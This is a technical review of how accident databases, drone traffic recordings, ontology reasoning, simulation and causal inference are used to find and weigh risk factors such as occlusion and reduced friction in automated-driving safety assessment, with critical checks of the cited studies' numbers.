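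GIDAS has no comparison group like the uninjured children. Its ranking is still useful for setting priorities because it shows the largest share of accidents that developers could prevent by dealing with each factor. Automated vehicles that handled occlusion perfectly could prevent at most 23% of these accidents. The realistic gain is smaller, since some of the accidents would have happened without the occlusion. If occlusion were present on 10% of kilometres and caused all the additional risk there, removing that risk would prevent about 14% of the accidents.

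Recordings of ordinary driving can supply exposure values. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses 63 hours of data from 20 experienced drivers on a prescribed route. Software found 1,300 cases of a vehicle ahead slowing down (about 21 per hour) and 297 cases of another vehicle cutting in (about five per hour). The route included urban roads, rural roads and motorways, but a single route can hardly represent a country, and rare factors would need far more driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes collecting data continuously from vehicles that cover many kilometres.

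Putze and colleagues raise a more basic objection to an earlier method that also relied on experienced drivers and a set route. How often a vehicle meets a type of scenario depends partly on how it drives. For example, other drivers may cut in more often if an automated car leaves a large gap to the car in front. Exposure values from human driving would then be wrong for the automated car, even if the recordings were perfectly representative.

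The accident data and the driving data also have to define the factor in the same way. UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, studied parking as a factor in urban accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists. Parking accounted for 5% of them by the official accident type, 9% by a more detailed classification in one state, and 18% when researchers read the accident descriptions. The figures come from different sets of accidents, so not all of the gap is due to the definition. But if analysts took q from the descriptions and e from a narrower category, they could easily find an increase in risk that does not exist.

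### Late factors and missing events

Strong braking probably ranks first because drivers brake hard to avoid collisions, and a vehicle that never braked hard would have more accidents. The 58% figure does not separate braking to avoid a collision from braking that endangered the traffic behind.

High relative speed and small distance are also ambiguous. Both can exist well before a conflict, but they describe almost any pair of road users about to collide. Yet small distance appears in only 13% of the accidents, so the query for it must be more restrictive than the name suggests.

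Intersections, reduced friction, occlusion, parked vehicles and the presence of pedestrians are more useful for early warnings than factors that arise during the conflict, because they are present beforehand. Dark clothing is also present beforehand, but a car cannot register it until it has detected the person. A ranking for early warning would have to leave out the factors that arise during the conflict, so its top entries would be quite different.

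Besides near misses, GIDAS lacks situations that human drivers can handle but an automated vehicle might not, as Neurohr and colleagues point out. For example, a reflection that makes a camera detect a second pedestrian causes human drivers no trouble, so it does not appear in records of their accidents. We therefore cannot conclude from GIDAS frequencies that such a factor is unimportant.

*An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) combines accident records with new measurements to fill part of this gap. The researchers use accident databases and police records to find places where relevant types of accident are common, then record traffic there. They also look for dangers that arise from an automated vehicle's sensors and software. They define a near miss as a scenario in which the road users avoided an accident mainly by chance. They can test this definition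 by randomly varying the details of a near miss in a simulation, which should produce results close to the real accident statistics. If none of the variations leads to a collision, the scenario was probably not a near miss in this sense.

*Test Scenario Fusion* combines accident data with traffic observations because no single source, whether police records, naturalistic driving studies or video, covers all six layers of the six-layer model well, and the available sources often describe different places and periods.

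### A benchmark for automated vehicles

The missing exposure matters much less if the aim is to compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Neurohr and colleagues suggest using the GIDAS figures as reference values for a positive risk balance, the requirement that automated driving cause less harm than human driving. They want to apply it separately to each class of scenario:

R_ADS(C, s) < R_human(C, s).

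Both sides of the comparison are accident rates per kilometre driven, so it doesn't require knowing how many of those kilometres involved the phenomenon. Comparing each phenomenon separately can also reveal weaknesses that an overall average would hide. For example, a fleet might cause fewer accidents than human drivers in total because it never speeds, but more at occluded crossings.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) makes a comparison of this kind for pedestrian crossings in Berlin. It assumes that 1,000 automated vans operating all year cause one death at a crossing, and converts this into deaths per operating hour. The reference value is deaths at crossings per hour of human driving in Berlin. Both rates are rough estimates, and rates from an accident database could make the human rate much more reliable.

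Comparing the accident rates of automated vehicles and human drivers takes a great deal of driving. Human drivers have 32.6 serious accidents with occlusion per billion kilometres. An automated fleet would have to drive about 92 million kilometres without such an accident before its developers could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. For fatal accidents with occlusion, where the human rate is about 0.4 per billion kilometres, the distance is roughly 7.5 billion kilometres. For most phenomena, developers would therefore have to rely on simulation or on less serious events.

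The comparison is fair only if both sides count the same kinds of accidents on similar roads. GIDAS covers police-reported accidents with injuries, so a fleet operator who also counted accidents that only scratched a bumper would make the fleet look worse than it is. A fleet that kept to wide roads without parked cars could beat the occlusion benchmark even if its software handled parked vans badly. Passengers on those roads would still be safer, but the result would be weak evidence of how the fleet would perform in a narrow residential street.

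The standard may also be too lenient. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a positive risk balance as a lower risk than with a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle, but GIDAS reflects the cars that were on the road, many of them old and without automatic emergency braking.

### Several factors at once

The matrix also shows which phenomena occur together. Babisch and others calculated the phi coefficient for all 6,670 pairs. The coefficient is 0 if two phenomena are independent, and 1 if each appears only when the other does. The expected numbers in the next table are those we would see if the phenomena were independent.

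| Pair | Accidents with both | Expected | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths and right-of-way violation | 2,367 | 1,456 | 0.35 |
| Crossing paths and occlusion | 2,384 | 1,640 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion and right-of-way violation | 1,158 | 606 | 0.25 |

The first correlation is partly a matter of definition, because it is hard to violate someone's right of way without crossing their path. The third could arise when a driver who cannot see a cyclist behind a parked van pulls out and unintentionally takes the cyclist's right of way, so that the accident counts under both headings. It would also arise if busy junctions tended to have both blocked views and careless drivers. Correlations among accidents need not match those in ordinary traffic. They can be higher if a combination of factors is especially dangerous, but without exposure data analysts cannot tell whether the combination is dangerous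 or just common.

Accident records are better suited to questions about severity, which concern only what happens once there is an accident. Serious or fatal injuries occurred in 15.4% of accidents with crossing paths and in 21.4% of those that also involved occlusion and a right-of-way violation. Based on the published rates, the share among accidents with crossing paths was 18.2% with occlusion and about 14.1% without it. One plausible explanation is that drivers who see the other person late hit them at a higher speed. Another is that parked cars more often hide pedestrians and cyclists, who are more easily injured than people in cars.

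Occlusion appears in more accidents than right-of-way violations by another road user do, but its fatal accident rate is less than half as high (0.4 compared with 0.9 per billion kilometres). Only about 0.2% of the accidents with occlusion were fatal, so its fatal accident rate is probably based on few cases.

The fatal accident that Schoenawa and Neurohr describe is an extreme example of factors occurring together. It happened on a rainy night at an intersection with a pedestrian crossing and tram rails. The road and its markings were in poor condition, and the surface was slippery. A pedestrian in dark clothing walked straight across the road. The list of factors also includes strong braking, as well as a red-light violation and a right-of-way violation by a road user other than the car, presumably the pedestrian. The list has 15 entries, and the total of 16 apparently comes from counting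 vulnerable and unpredictable road users separately.

Such factors can together cause a collision that neither would cause alone, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a driver travelling at 50 km/h takes one second to react. The car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and at 2.9 m/s² on a slippery one, as in the earlier examples. The driver notices a pedestrian in light clothing at 50 metres, but one in dark clothing only at 30 metres.

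| | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| Light clothing, seen at 50 m | stops after 26 m | stops after 47 m |
| Dark clothing, seen at 30 m | stops after 26 m | hits the pedestrian at 36 km/h |

The collision happens only when the pedestrian wears dark clothing and the road is slippery. Changing either factor would prevent it, so asking what percentage of it was due to the clothing is pointless.

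Some of the listed factors may not have contributed to the accident. The tram rails and faded markings may have made no difference, and the strong braking probably reduced the impact speed. Each has the same value of 1 in the matrix. To find out which factors mattered, analysts would have to reconstruct the accident and vary them one at a time and in combination.

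## Finding the factors in recorded traffic

Unlike accident files, recordings of ordinary traffic include uneventful encounters and show the order in which things happened. Westhofen and colleagues used both in the 2022 kindergarten paper. They wrote software that recognises criticality phenomena in drone recordings, examined how the phenomena relate to each other, and compared them with two criticality metrics in one encounter. Their basic hypothesis is that relevant phenomena often occur before a metric indicates rising criticality.

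### From a sentence to a rule

The software relies on an ontology, which is a machine-readable vocabulary with logical rules. It contains classes such as "vehicle", relations such as "drives", and statements about how these fit together. A.U.T.O., the ontology from the VVM project, consists of 26 files. They follow the six-layer model, with extra modules for matters such as time, geometry and perception. The definition of a bicyclist as a human who rides a bicycle is written

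Bicyclist ≡ Human ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle.

A program called a reasoner derives new facts from such definitions and the recorded data. For example, if the data include the facts that h is a human, b is a bicycle and h rides b, the reasoner infers that h is a bicyclist.

The reasoner treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. In an example from Westhofen and colleagues, a perception system fails to detect somebody in a carnival costume. The reasoner does not infer from the missing detection that nobody is there.

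Their worked example of a phenomenon is a cyclist who misuses a pedestrian crossing. Under German traffic law, cyclists have no right of way on such a crossing while mounted. The corresponding rule has four conditions:

1. In one scene, the cyclist is on a lane that is not meant for vehicles, such as a pavement.
2. In the next scene, the same cyclist is on a pedestrian crossing.
3. The crossing lies across a lane that is meant for vehicles.
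4. Somebody is driving a vehicle on that lane, and its path intersects the cyclist's.

If all four conditions hold, the reasoner adds the fact that the phenomenon applies to this cyclist. Someone who gets off and pushes the bicycle is not a bicyclist by the definition above, so they do not trigger the rule. The rule misses a cyclist who turns onto the crossing from the carriageway, because the first condition fails.

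The team formalised 16 of the roughly 300 phenomena in its catalogue. Some definitions are exact, given the terms they use, while others are deliberately too wide or too narrow. For example, "vulnerable road user with road access" covers every pedestrian or cyclist within 4 metres of a driving lane, including people who don't intend to cross. "Misconduct" covers only vehicles without lights at night and the misuse of pedestrian crossings, so it misses speeding and running red lights.

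Several of the 16 factors closely resemble metrics. The software detects "intersecting planned paths" by extending both road users' movements in straight lines and checking whether these cross within 8 seconds. It also applies a 3-second limit to how close the encounter is. This is very similar to applying a threshold to predictive encroachment time, and it depends on the same kind of motion model. "Small distance" means that the areas two road users could reach within one second overlap. Neither factor is likely to give much earlier warning than a metric, so any early warning has to come from phenomena such as occlusion.

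### From drone video to phenomena

The recordings come from inD, a dataset of road users' movements that drones filmed at four German intersections. The software first converts positions, speeds and map data into logical facts, for example that an object is a pedestrian and that it is in a particular scene.

Description logic is poorly suited to geometry, so ordinary code computes whether one object hides another or how far apart two road users are. The code adds the results as new facts, the reasoner infers further facts from them, and the two steps alternate until the code has no new facts to add.

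The amount of data is a serious obstacle. According to Westhofen and colleagues, a busy urban scene may contain 80 moving objects and 200 parts of the road and its surroundings. Thirty seconds at three scenes per second produce at least 25,000 entries and more than 600 million possible pairs. The software avoids most of these pairs by analysing each scene separately, since the relation between a lane in one scene and a car in another is irrelevant. For rules that span several scenes, such as the one about the cyclist, it then keeps only the entries that matter for the order of events.

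Even so, the researchers say the reasoner, Pellet, needs a great deal of time and memory. They give no running times or error rate, although they mention one case of hard braking that the software missed. Calculating an error rate would require people to label the same scenes by hand.

### Hundreds of phenomena per second

The main evaluation used 16 scenarios, four from each intersection. They included 361 road users and lasted three minutes in total. The software analysed one scene per second, 183 in all. To save effort, the researchers left out phenomena that span several scenes, including the misuse of crossings. The table gives the average number of cases per road user in each scene.

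| Phenomenon | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 | Intersection 3 | Intersection 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded traffic infrastructure | 21.8 | 13.1 | 47.7 | 32.1 |
| Occlusion | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Occluded pedestrian | 0.81 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| High relative speed | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.99 |
| Small distance | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Vulnerable road user with road access | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
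| Intersecting planned paths | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Strong braking | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software found 114,922 cases in total, or 628 per scene. The paper converts this into about 1.74 per road user, which doesn't fit the table. It divides 628 by all 361 road users, but these were spread over 16 scenarios. An average scenario had about 23 road users, so there were roughly 28 cases per road user.

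Most of the cases are hidden road infrastructure, a class that includes every lane and sign. Excluding these cases, each road user still has 2.5 to 4.2 cases per scene, although occluded pedestrians probably also count under "occlusion".

The numbers are high partly because the definitions are broad. An object counts as occluded if any part of it is hidden, even if a lamp post covers only a pedestrian's shoulder. The calculation is two-dimensional and treats every opaque object with a height above zero as blocking the view, so a knee-high wall can count as hiding a bus. It also assumes that the observer looks in all directions at once. Relative speed counts as high from a quarter of the speed limit, so where the limit is 50 km/h, a car passing a parked one at 13 km/h meets the definition.

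So many phenomena are present at once that almost every conflict will have at least one. Westhofen and colleagues would take a falling number of unexplained conflicts as a sign that the list is complete, but this check has the same weakness as the count of unexplained accidents in GIDAS.

### Which came first

The comparison with metrics covers a single encounter, in which two vehicles pass each other. Westhofen and colleagues chose it from 22 inD scenarios for which Schneider and others had already calculated TTC and required acceleration.

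| Time in the recording | Event |
|---|---|
| 1041.56 s | The occlusion between the two vehicles ends |
| 1044.7 s | Both metrics begin a steady approach to their most critical values |
| 1046.7 s | The vehicles have finished passing each other |

The occlusion therefore ended 3.1 seconds before the metrics began to approach critical values. That much warning would be valuable, since a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 40 metres in this time. The software also found high relative speed, but only while the vehicles were passing each other, so it gave no comparable warning.

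It is unclear whether the occlusion contributed to what followed. The drivers could see each other for about three seconds before the metrics reacted, and the researchers say only that the factors may have played a role. The metric values are also questionable. TTC fell to 0.6 seconds, and avoiding the predicted collision by braking would have required 11.8 m/s², more than an ordinary car can achieve even on a dry road. Yet the vehicles completed the manoeuvre, so either a driver steered clear at the last moment or the motion model predicted a collision that was never likely. Schneider and others had found false alarms of this kind in the same study of urban traffic. If this was another false alarm, the example shows only that an occlusion preceded an error in the metric.

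A second test of the order used the 16 scenarios but compared phenomena only with each other. The researchers expected intersecting paths to appear more often after occlusions than before them. They instead report a result for small distances, which began on average 0.87 seconds after occlusions, with a standard deviation of 5.83 seconds.

This is very weak support. The average lag is shorter than the one-second interval between scenes, as the researchers point out. If the lags followed a normal distribution, the occlusion would have come first in about 56% of cases and the small distance in 44%. Distinguishing such an average from zero with the usual 95% confidence would take about 170 independent cases, and encounters from the same few seconds of traffic are not independent.

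The short recordings may also favour the hypothesis. The scenarios last about 11 seconds on average, and anything already present when a recording begins appears to start at that moment. A parked van often hides somebody from the start, whereas two road users usually need a few seconds to come close to each other. Occlusions would therefore tend to come first even if they had no influence on what happened later.

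Neurohr and colleagues treat the order in which phenomena occur as an initial hint of a causal relation, and these data can provide little more than that.

### How often nothing follows

A phenomenon can precede every conflict and still be a poor warning if it is also usually present when no conflict follows. The kindergarten paper does not estimate how often phenomena occur without a subsequent conflict. Its closest figure is a count of all car-pedestrian pairs in the 16 scenarios.

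| | Occlusion | No occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Intersecting paths | 7 | 1 |
| No intersecting paths | 846 | 532 |

If a car used occlusion to predict that its path would intersect a pedestrian's, it would catch seven of the eight cases, a sensitivity of 0.88. But it would also flag 846 of the 1,378 pairs whose paths did not intersect, so its specificity would be 0.39 and fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

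Even the association is uncertain. Intersecting paths were about four times as common with occlusion as without it, but there were only eight cases. If occlusion made no difference, at least seven of the eight would still fall among the occluded pairs about 12% of the time. The phi coefficient is 0.04, which the researchers describe as subtle evidence.

For a real vehicle, the proportion of correct warnings would probably be even lower. The table ignores the order of events, so some of the seven occlusions may have begun after the paths intersected. Intersecting paths are also much more common than conflicts, because one road user often passes before the other arrives. Most importantly, all 853 occluded pairs involve an actual pedestrian, whom the drone could see from above. A car can tell only that it cannot see into an area, and most such areas are empty.

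A later paper, *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2024), gives an example requirement that suits this position better. A car must adapt its speed whenever the absence of pedestrians is not guaranteed. The reasoner treats missing facts as unknown, which prevents the software from mistaking an unseen pedestrian for an empty pavement. The drawback is that the condition holds almost everywhere in a city.

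As with alerts from metrics, the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the car's response. A warning that is wrong 99 times in 100 may justify slowing from 50 to 40 km/h beside a row of parked vans, but not hard braking. At intersection 2, an average of 1.3 pedestrians were at least partly hidden from each road user at any moment, so a car that slowed for each of them would hardly ever drive at normal speed.

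Analysts can make the warning more selective by combining phenomena. A project poster by Westhofen, *Ontologies as a connecting and formal element for developing automated systems*, gives the example of a pedestrian who is occluded while a car passes parked vehicles on an urban two-lane road. Analysts could also require that most of the pedestrian be hidden, since the software records what share is hidden. Each added condition removes some false alarms, but it may also exclude situations that lead to conflicts.

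To find the right balance, researchers would need two probabilities for each phenomenon C:

P(conflict within h seconds | C) and P(conflict within h seconds | not C).

The first shows how often a warning would be justified, and comparing it with the second shows whether C helps predict conflicts. Researchers would also have to count the conflicts that C did not precede. Three minutes of traffic with almost no hard braking is too little data to calculate these figures. Many hours of recordings might be enough, if the metric used to identify conflicts works at intersections.

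### What a drone cannot record

Drones are well suited to studying occlusion because they show both the hidden pedestrian and the car, which no single vehicle can do, and because drivers rarely notice the drones. They are unsuitable for studying many other phenomena.

Recorded movements contain almost no information about friction. A car's deceleration can't exceed the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration, so a car that brakes at 2 m/s² shows only that the coefficient is at least about 0.2. Dry asphalt meets that condition, but so does the slippery road in the earlier examples, where the coefficient is 0.3. The recording shows how much grip the road has only if a driver brakes or corners at the limit of the tyres, and few drivers do this in three minutes of ordinary traffic.

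Hail and heavy rain are missing because small drones can hardly fly in them and their cameras would record little. The ontology has rules for heavy rain, which starts at 10 millimetres per hour, and for air temperatures below freezing, but the published counts include neither. They also leave out schools and kindergartens near the road, so the evaluation did not test the paper's opening example of children at pick-up time.

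Other factors are too small to see from above, or depend on the road user's own view. Westhofen and colleagues note that some recordings do not show turn signals, and in these the software cannot recognise any phenomenon that depends on the signals. Glare, a dirty camera lens or a misclassified pedestrian exists only for a particular observer. To include such faults, the method would have to use vehicle data, which are incomplete and uncertain. The 2022 version assumes that every recorded fact is correct.

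### Faster software, synthetic traffic

Later work on the ontology has concentrated on speed. In 2024, Westhofen and colleagues introduced a query language for events that unfold over time, such as passing a parked vehicle. By then, the ontology had 676 classes and 213 relations. The researchers had drone data from a German intersection, but the data were unsuitable for a thorough evaluation because they were proprietary and could not be scaled up. They therefore generated artificial traffic in 20-second scenarios with ten scenes per second.

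The fastest query took 25.5 seconds, longer than the traffic it analysed, and some reached the ten-hour limit. In 2025, Westhofen, Jung and Neider presented a faster method in *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting*. It was on average 19 times as fast in the tests that both methods finished, though the gain varied greatly. The table shows the time each method needed for the largest test at a T-junction.

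| Query | 2024 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths with a pedestrian or cyclist | 626 s | 17 s |
| Passing a parked vehicle | 2,938 s | 133 s |
| Turning right | 1,420 s | 904 s |
| Changing lanes without signalling | 13,409 s | 4,971 s |

Only the first query now takes less time than the 20 seconds of traffic it covers, and these figures exclude loading the data. The queries are fast enough for searching test recordings overnight, but a car that has to recognise a parked van before reaching it would need a much simpler set of rules or a different method.

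Neither paper compares phenomena with metrics, and their artificial traffic would be a poor basis for such a comparison. Pedestrians start to cross the road with a probability of 0.7% at each time step, and vehicles yield when they predict that paths will intersect. Any link between a parked van and a later conflict would therefore depend on how the programmers wrote these rules.

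## Simulation and causal models of single factors

Recorded traffic does not show how an encounter would have gone without a particular factor, such as a parked van. In a simulation, engineers can change that factor and leave everything else unchanged. The VVM project took this approach in 100,000 simulated runs at a pedestrian crossing. Some of its researchers also worked out how to estimate a factor's effect from data on real traffic, where nobody can control factors such as ice. Both approaches use a criticality metric to measure the effect, so the results depend on how good that metric is.

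### 100,000 runs at a pedestrian crossing

Neurohr and colleagues used the driving simulator CarMaker to model a pedestrian who comes out from behind the corner of a house and walks across a road with two vehicles parked at the roadside. Between runs, they varied the car's speed from 2 to 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed from 1 to 10 km/h, and the point on the car's front that would hit the pedestrian. They also varied three quantities that represent criticality phenomena.

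| Phenomenon | Quantity | Full range | Counts as present | Counts as absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | distance from the crossing to the nearest parked vehicle | 0 to 11 m | 0 to 2.2 m | 8.8 to 11 m |
| Reduced friction | friction coefficient | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Reduced visibility | range of sight in fog | 40 to 170 m | 40 to 66 m | 144 to 170 m |

The car's starting distance follows from the other values:

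s_car = v_car · (s_ped + Δs) / v_ped,

where s_ped is the pedestrian's starting distance and Δs shifts the point of impact by up to a metre to either side. A pedestrian who walks at 5 km/h and has 5 metres to go needs 3.6 seconds, so a car travelling at 30 km/h starts 30 metres away. Every run would therefore end in a collision if the car did nothing.

The car holds its speed until its simulated camera detects the pedestrian, then brakes to a stop. It does not slow down for the parked vehicles, the fog or the ice, so it lacks the caution that criticality phenomena are meant to make possible.

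Each run's score is the highest value it reaches on MerLin, a metric developed in the project. MerLin surrounds each road user with a bell-shaped field that stretches in the direction of movement. Its value rises towards a maximum of 1 as the fields overlap.

Because the three quantities vary continuously, almost no run is completely free of all three phenomena. Neurohr and colleagues therefore treat the lowest fifth of each range as "present" and the highest fifth as "absent". This gives eight combinations, from no phenomenon to all three. If the sampling spread the runs evenly, each combination contains 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 800 runs, and the comparison excludes the other 93,600.

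The average criticality score rose with each added phenomenon. No run was highly critical when all three were absent, but some were when only one was present. With occlusion, the highly critical runs were mostly those in which both road users moved fast and the pedestrian would hit the near side of the car. Reduced friction produced a similar pattern with fewer mid-range scores, probably because a car on ice tends either to stop in time or to slide straight through.

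The averages have no error bars, but an average of 800 values between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.018, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than about 0.05 between two groups. The researchers also set the friction independently of the speeds, so slippery runs did not have faster cars or slower pedestrians than the others. Within the simulation, the phenomena therefore caused the increase. How far this result applies to real crossings depends on how realistic the runs are and on what MerLin measures.

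### What the runs leave out

The simulated pedestrian never looks up, stops or hurries. Real pedestrians often wait when a car approaches too fast, and a driver or an automated car can count on this to some extent. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the danger, especially at low speeds, when a pedestrian has plenty of time to react.

The friction values are lower than the label "reduced friction" suggests. Neurohr and colleagues give 0.1 as the coefficient of an icy road and note that 0 does not occur in reality. If the values are evenly spread, half of the "reduced friction" runs are on a surface more slippery than an icy road. The next table shows the braking distance from 30 km/h at different coefficients.

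| Friction coefficient | Braking distance from 30 km/h |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 m |
| 0.1 (ice) | 35 m |
| 0.2 | 18 m |
| 0.4 | 9 m |
| 0.9 | 4 m |

A wet road with a coefficient of 0.4 belongs to neither group. The comparison therefore provides evidence about ice, and very little about rain.

The occlusion comparison has the opposite problem, because the house still hides the pedestrian in the runs without parked vehicles. The comparison therefore measures only what the parked vehicles add, and their effect could be larger at a crossing with an otherwise clear view.

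Reduced visibility from fog alone produced highly critical runs across the whole range of speeds. This is puzzling, because a car that can stop in 4 metres should not need to see further than 40 metres. The simulated camera, a gentle brake setting or MerLin itself may explain the result.

Every run starts on a collision course, so the study estimates how much worse a parked van makes an encounter when someone is about to step into the car's path. It cannot show how often a parked van has this effect.

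### Four metrics, one set of runs

Neurohr and colleagues compared four metrics over the same 100,000 runs. All four were high when a fast pedestrian stepped in front of the near side of a fast car, but they disagreed in other cases. For example, when the point of impact moved from the near side of the car to the far side, one metric, COP, fell sharply, but there was little change in the Evasion Threat Metrics, which estimate the probability of injury if the car can no longer avoid a collision by braking or steering.

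The metrics differed most clearly for very slow cars and fast pedestrians. MerLin and the Evasion Threat Metrics rated many of these runs as critical, while COP did not. In one run, the car had stopped just in front of the crossing without a collision, but MerLin was still close to its maximum of 1. MerLin uses only positions and velocities, so it probably gives similar scores to a pedestrian walking briskly past the bumper of a stationary car and a pedestrian about to be hit.

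This matters for the main result because the published comparison of the phenomena uses MerLin. No run without phenomena was highly critical, so the run with the stopped car must have involved some occlusion, ice or fog. These phenomena delay detection or lengthen the braking distance, so the car stops closer to the pedestrian. Part of the measured increase may therefore come from cars that stopped safely but with a smaller margin, which is a disadvantage but far less serious than a collision.

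MerLin's upper limit could also hide how phenomena interact. The researchers thought the pattern for two phenomena looked like the two single patterns superimposed. But if occlusion alone brings a run's score close to 1, adding ice can hardly raise it, even if the ice turns a light impact into a serious one.

### Observing a slippery road and making one

On real roads, slippery and dry conditions differ in more than friction, because bad weather also changes how fast people drive, who is out walking and how far everyone can see. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, by Tjark Koopmann (not the Philip Koopman mentioned earlier) and colleagues, addresses this problem with the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

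Pearl's theory distinguishes between observing a value and setting it. E(φ | X = slippery) is the average value of a metric φ on roads that happen to be slippery. E(φ | do(X = slippery)) is the average if somebody made the road slippery and changed nothing else.

Suppose cars must stop at a line 40 metres ahead, and the road allows a deceleration of 8 m/s² when dry and 2.9 m/s² when slippery. The metric is the brake threat number (BTN), the required deceleration divided by the available deceleration.

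| | Dry | Slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Approach at 50 km/h | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Approach at 30 km/h | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Suppose also that 10% of approaches are on slippery roads and that drivers slow down in bad weather. On dry roads 80% of them approach at 50 km/h, and on slippery roads only 20% do. The average BTN is then 0.263 on dry roads and 0.406 on slippery ones. This difference of 0.14 underestimates the effect of friction, because most drivers on slippery roads were slow.

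To find the effect of friction itself, the analyst calculates what would happen with the same mix of speeds on both surfaces. Overall, 74% of drivers approach at 50 km/h. With this mix, the average BTN is 0.251 on a dry road and 0.693 on a slippery one, a difference of 0.44. The general formula is

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) · P(S = s).

Here S is the adjustment set, the variables the analyst has to hold constant. In the example it contains only speed. The formula weights each speed by how common it is overall, while a simple average weights it by how common it is on that surface.

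The hard part is choosing S, which has to block every path by which something else could influence both friction and the metric, and must not contain anything that friction affects. The calculation above is right if drivers slow down because they see rain. If they slow down because they feel the tyres slip, their speed is an effect of the friction, and holding it constant removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. The result would describe the effect of ice on a driver who does not respond to it. The data may look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to use knowledge of how people drive to decide which one applies.

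### The graph for friction

Analysts record such decisions in a graph, with arrows from causes to their possible direct effects. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct influence.

Koopmann and colleagues drew a graph of about 50 variables for reduced friction, which they define as a coefficient of 0.4 or less. Place, season and weather influence temperature, humidity and precipitation, which determine how wet or icy the road is. The road's material, roughness and dirt also affect friction, as do the type, pressure and temperature of the tyres. Friction limits how hard the car can brake and how sharply it can turn. A separate branch runs from the planned route and speed to the braking and cornering the car needs. Both branches lead to the metric, which combines the BTN with a similar ratio for steering.

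The graph applies to a car on a bend or at a junction, with no roadworks and no other vehicle influencing the car. This keeps the graph manageable. If a car reacts to a cyclist who reacts to the car, the arrows form a loop, which the method does not allow. Koopmann and colleagues suggest time-dependent models for such cases but leave them to future work, so the friction graph does not yet cover the pedestrian crossing.

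The usual metrics would not work without another vehicle to hit, so this metric calculates the required braking and steering from the driving task, such as staying in lane or stopping at a red light. A bend with a radius of 50 metres requires a lateral acceleration of 3.9 m/s² at 50 km/h. If the road allows 8 m/s², the steering ratio is 0.5. If it allows only 2.9 m/s², the ratio is 1.3 and the car will leave its lane. At 40 km/h on the same slippery surface, the ratio is 0.9. Unlike the versions based on a predicted collision, this metric can therefore respond to ice on an empty road, even before the car reaches the bend if the friction there is known.

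Software used the graph to find an adjustment set of nine variables: planned acceleration, planned steering, speed, two measures of tyre slip, and the tyres' type, wet-grip rating, pressure and temperature. None of them describes the weather, so engineers can estimate the effect of friction without measuring humidity or dew point.

The adjustment set includes planned acceleration and speed. An adjustment set must exclude anything that friction influences, so the graph treats both as unaffected by friction. This holds for a car that ignores the road surface, but the method is supposed to help design cautious cars that estimate the grip and slow down accordingly. For those cars, the graph needs another arrow, and adjusting for the nine variables no longer gives the full effect of friction.

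The adjustment formula also needs a lot of data, because it requires an estimate for every combination of values in the adjustment set. If each of the nine variables has only three levels, there are 19,683 combinations, and treating friction as either normal or reduced doubles that number. Some combinations, such as summer tyres at full speed on black ice, will rarely appear in the data. Friction is also difficult to measure. *Exploring pavement friction variability factors using ensemble trees and causal inference* (2025) studies data that road operators collect specifically to measure friction, and notes that even such measurements often vary for unexplained reasons, which limits their use.

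Koopmann and colleagues left estimating the effect of friction to future work. The 2025 journal version of their paper uses a simpler main example, the effect of friction on the BTN alone.

### The four causal questions

The analysis of a phenomenon has to answer four questions. The last column applies them to the invented stop-line example.

| Question | For reduced friction | Stop-line example |
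|---|---|---|
| Q1: Do the modelled causes explain when the phenomenon occurs? | Do weather, road surface and tyres account for coefficients of 0.4 or less? | not modelled |
| Q2: How strongly does the phenomenon affect criticality? | How much does low friction raise the metric? | from 0.25 to 0.69 |
| Q3: How much of the measured criticality does it explain? | How much lower would the overall average be without slippery roads? | 9% |
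| Q4: How much would a safety principle reduce criticality? | What would slowing down achieve? | from 0.69 to 0.30 |

For Q2, the researchers use the average causal effect (ACE) and the relative causal effect (RCE):

ACE = E(φ | do(X = cp)) − E(φ | do(X = ¬cp))

RCE = E(φ | do(X = cp)) / E(φ | do(X = ¬cp)),

where cp means that the phenomenon is present and ¬cp that it is absent. In the example, ACE is 0.44 and RCE is 2.8. For Q3, they compare the average without the phenomenon to the actual average:

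σ = 1 − E(φ | do(X = ¬cp)) / E(φ).

The example gives 1 − 0.251/0.277, or about 0.09. Slippery roads almost triple the BTN but account for only 9% of its overall average, because they are rare and most drivers slow down on them. A factor can therefore score high on Q2 and low on Q3, and an analyst who considered only Q3 might drop a rare but serious danger.

These formulas restrict the choice of metric. Koopmann and colleagues require a metric that is never negative and rises with danger. Time-to-collision in its usual form does not qualify, because it falls as danger rises and a single encounter with an infinite value would make the average infinite. They also require a yes-or-no definition of the phenomenon. For heavy rain, they cite an American threshold of 7.6 millimetres per hour and a German one of 10, and they warn that a very low threshold could make the effect disappear.

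The only effect sizes in the paper come from an example, invented to illustrate the formulas, in which heavy rain lengthens the braking distance. ACE is 0.2, RCE is 1.5 and σ is 0.14. The ACE and RCE values imply that the braking distance is long in 40% of cases without heavy rain and in 60% with it.

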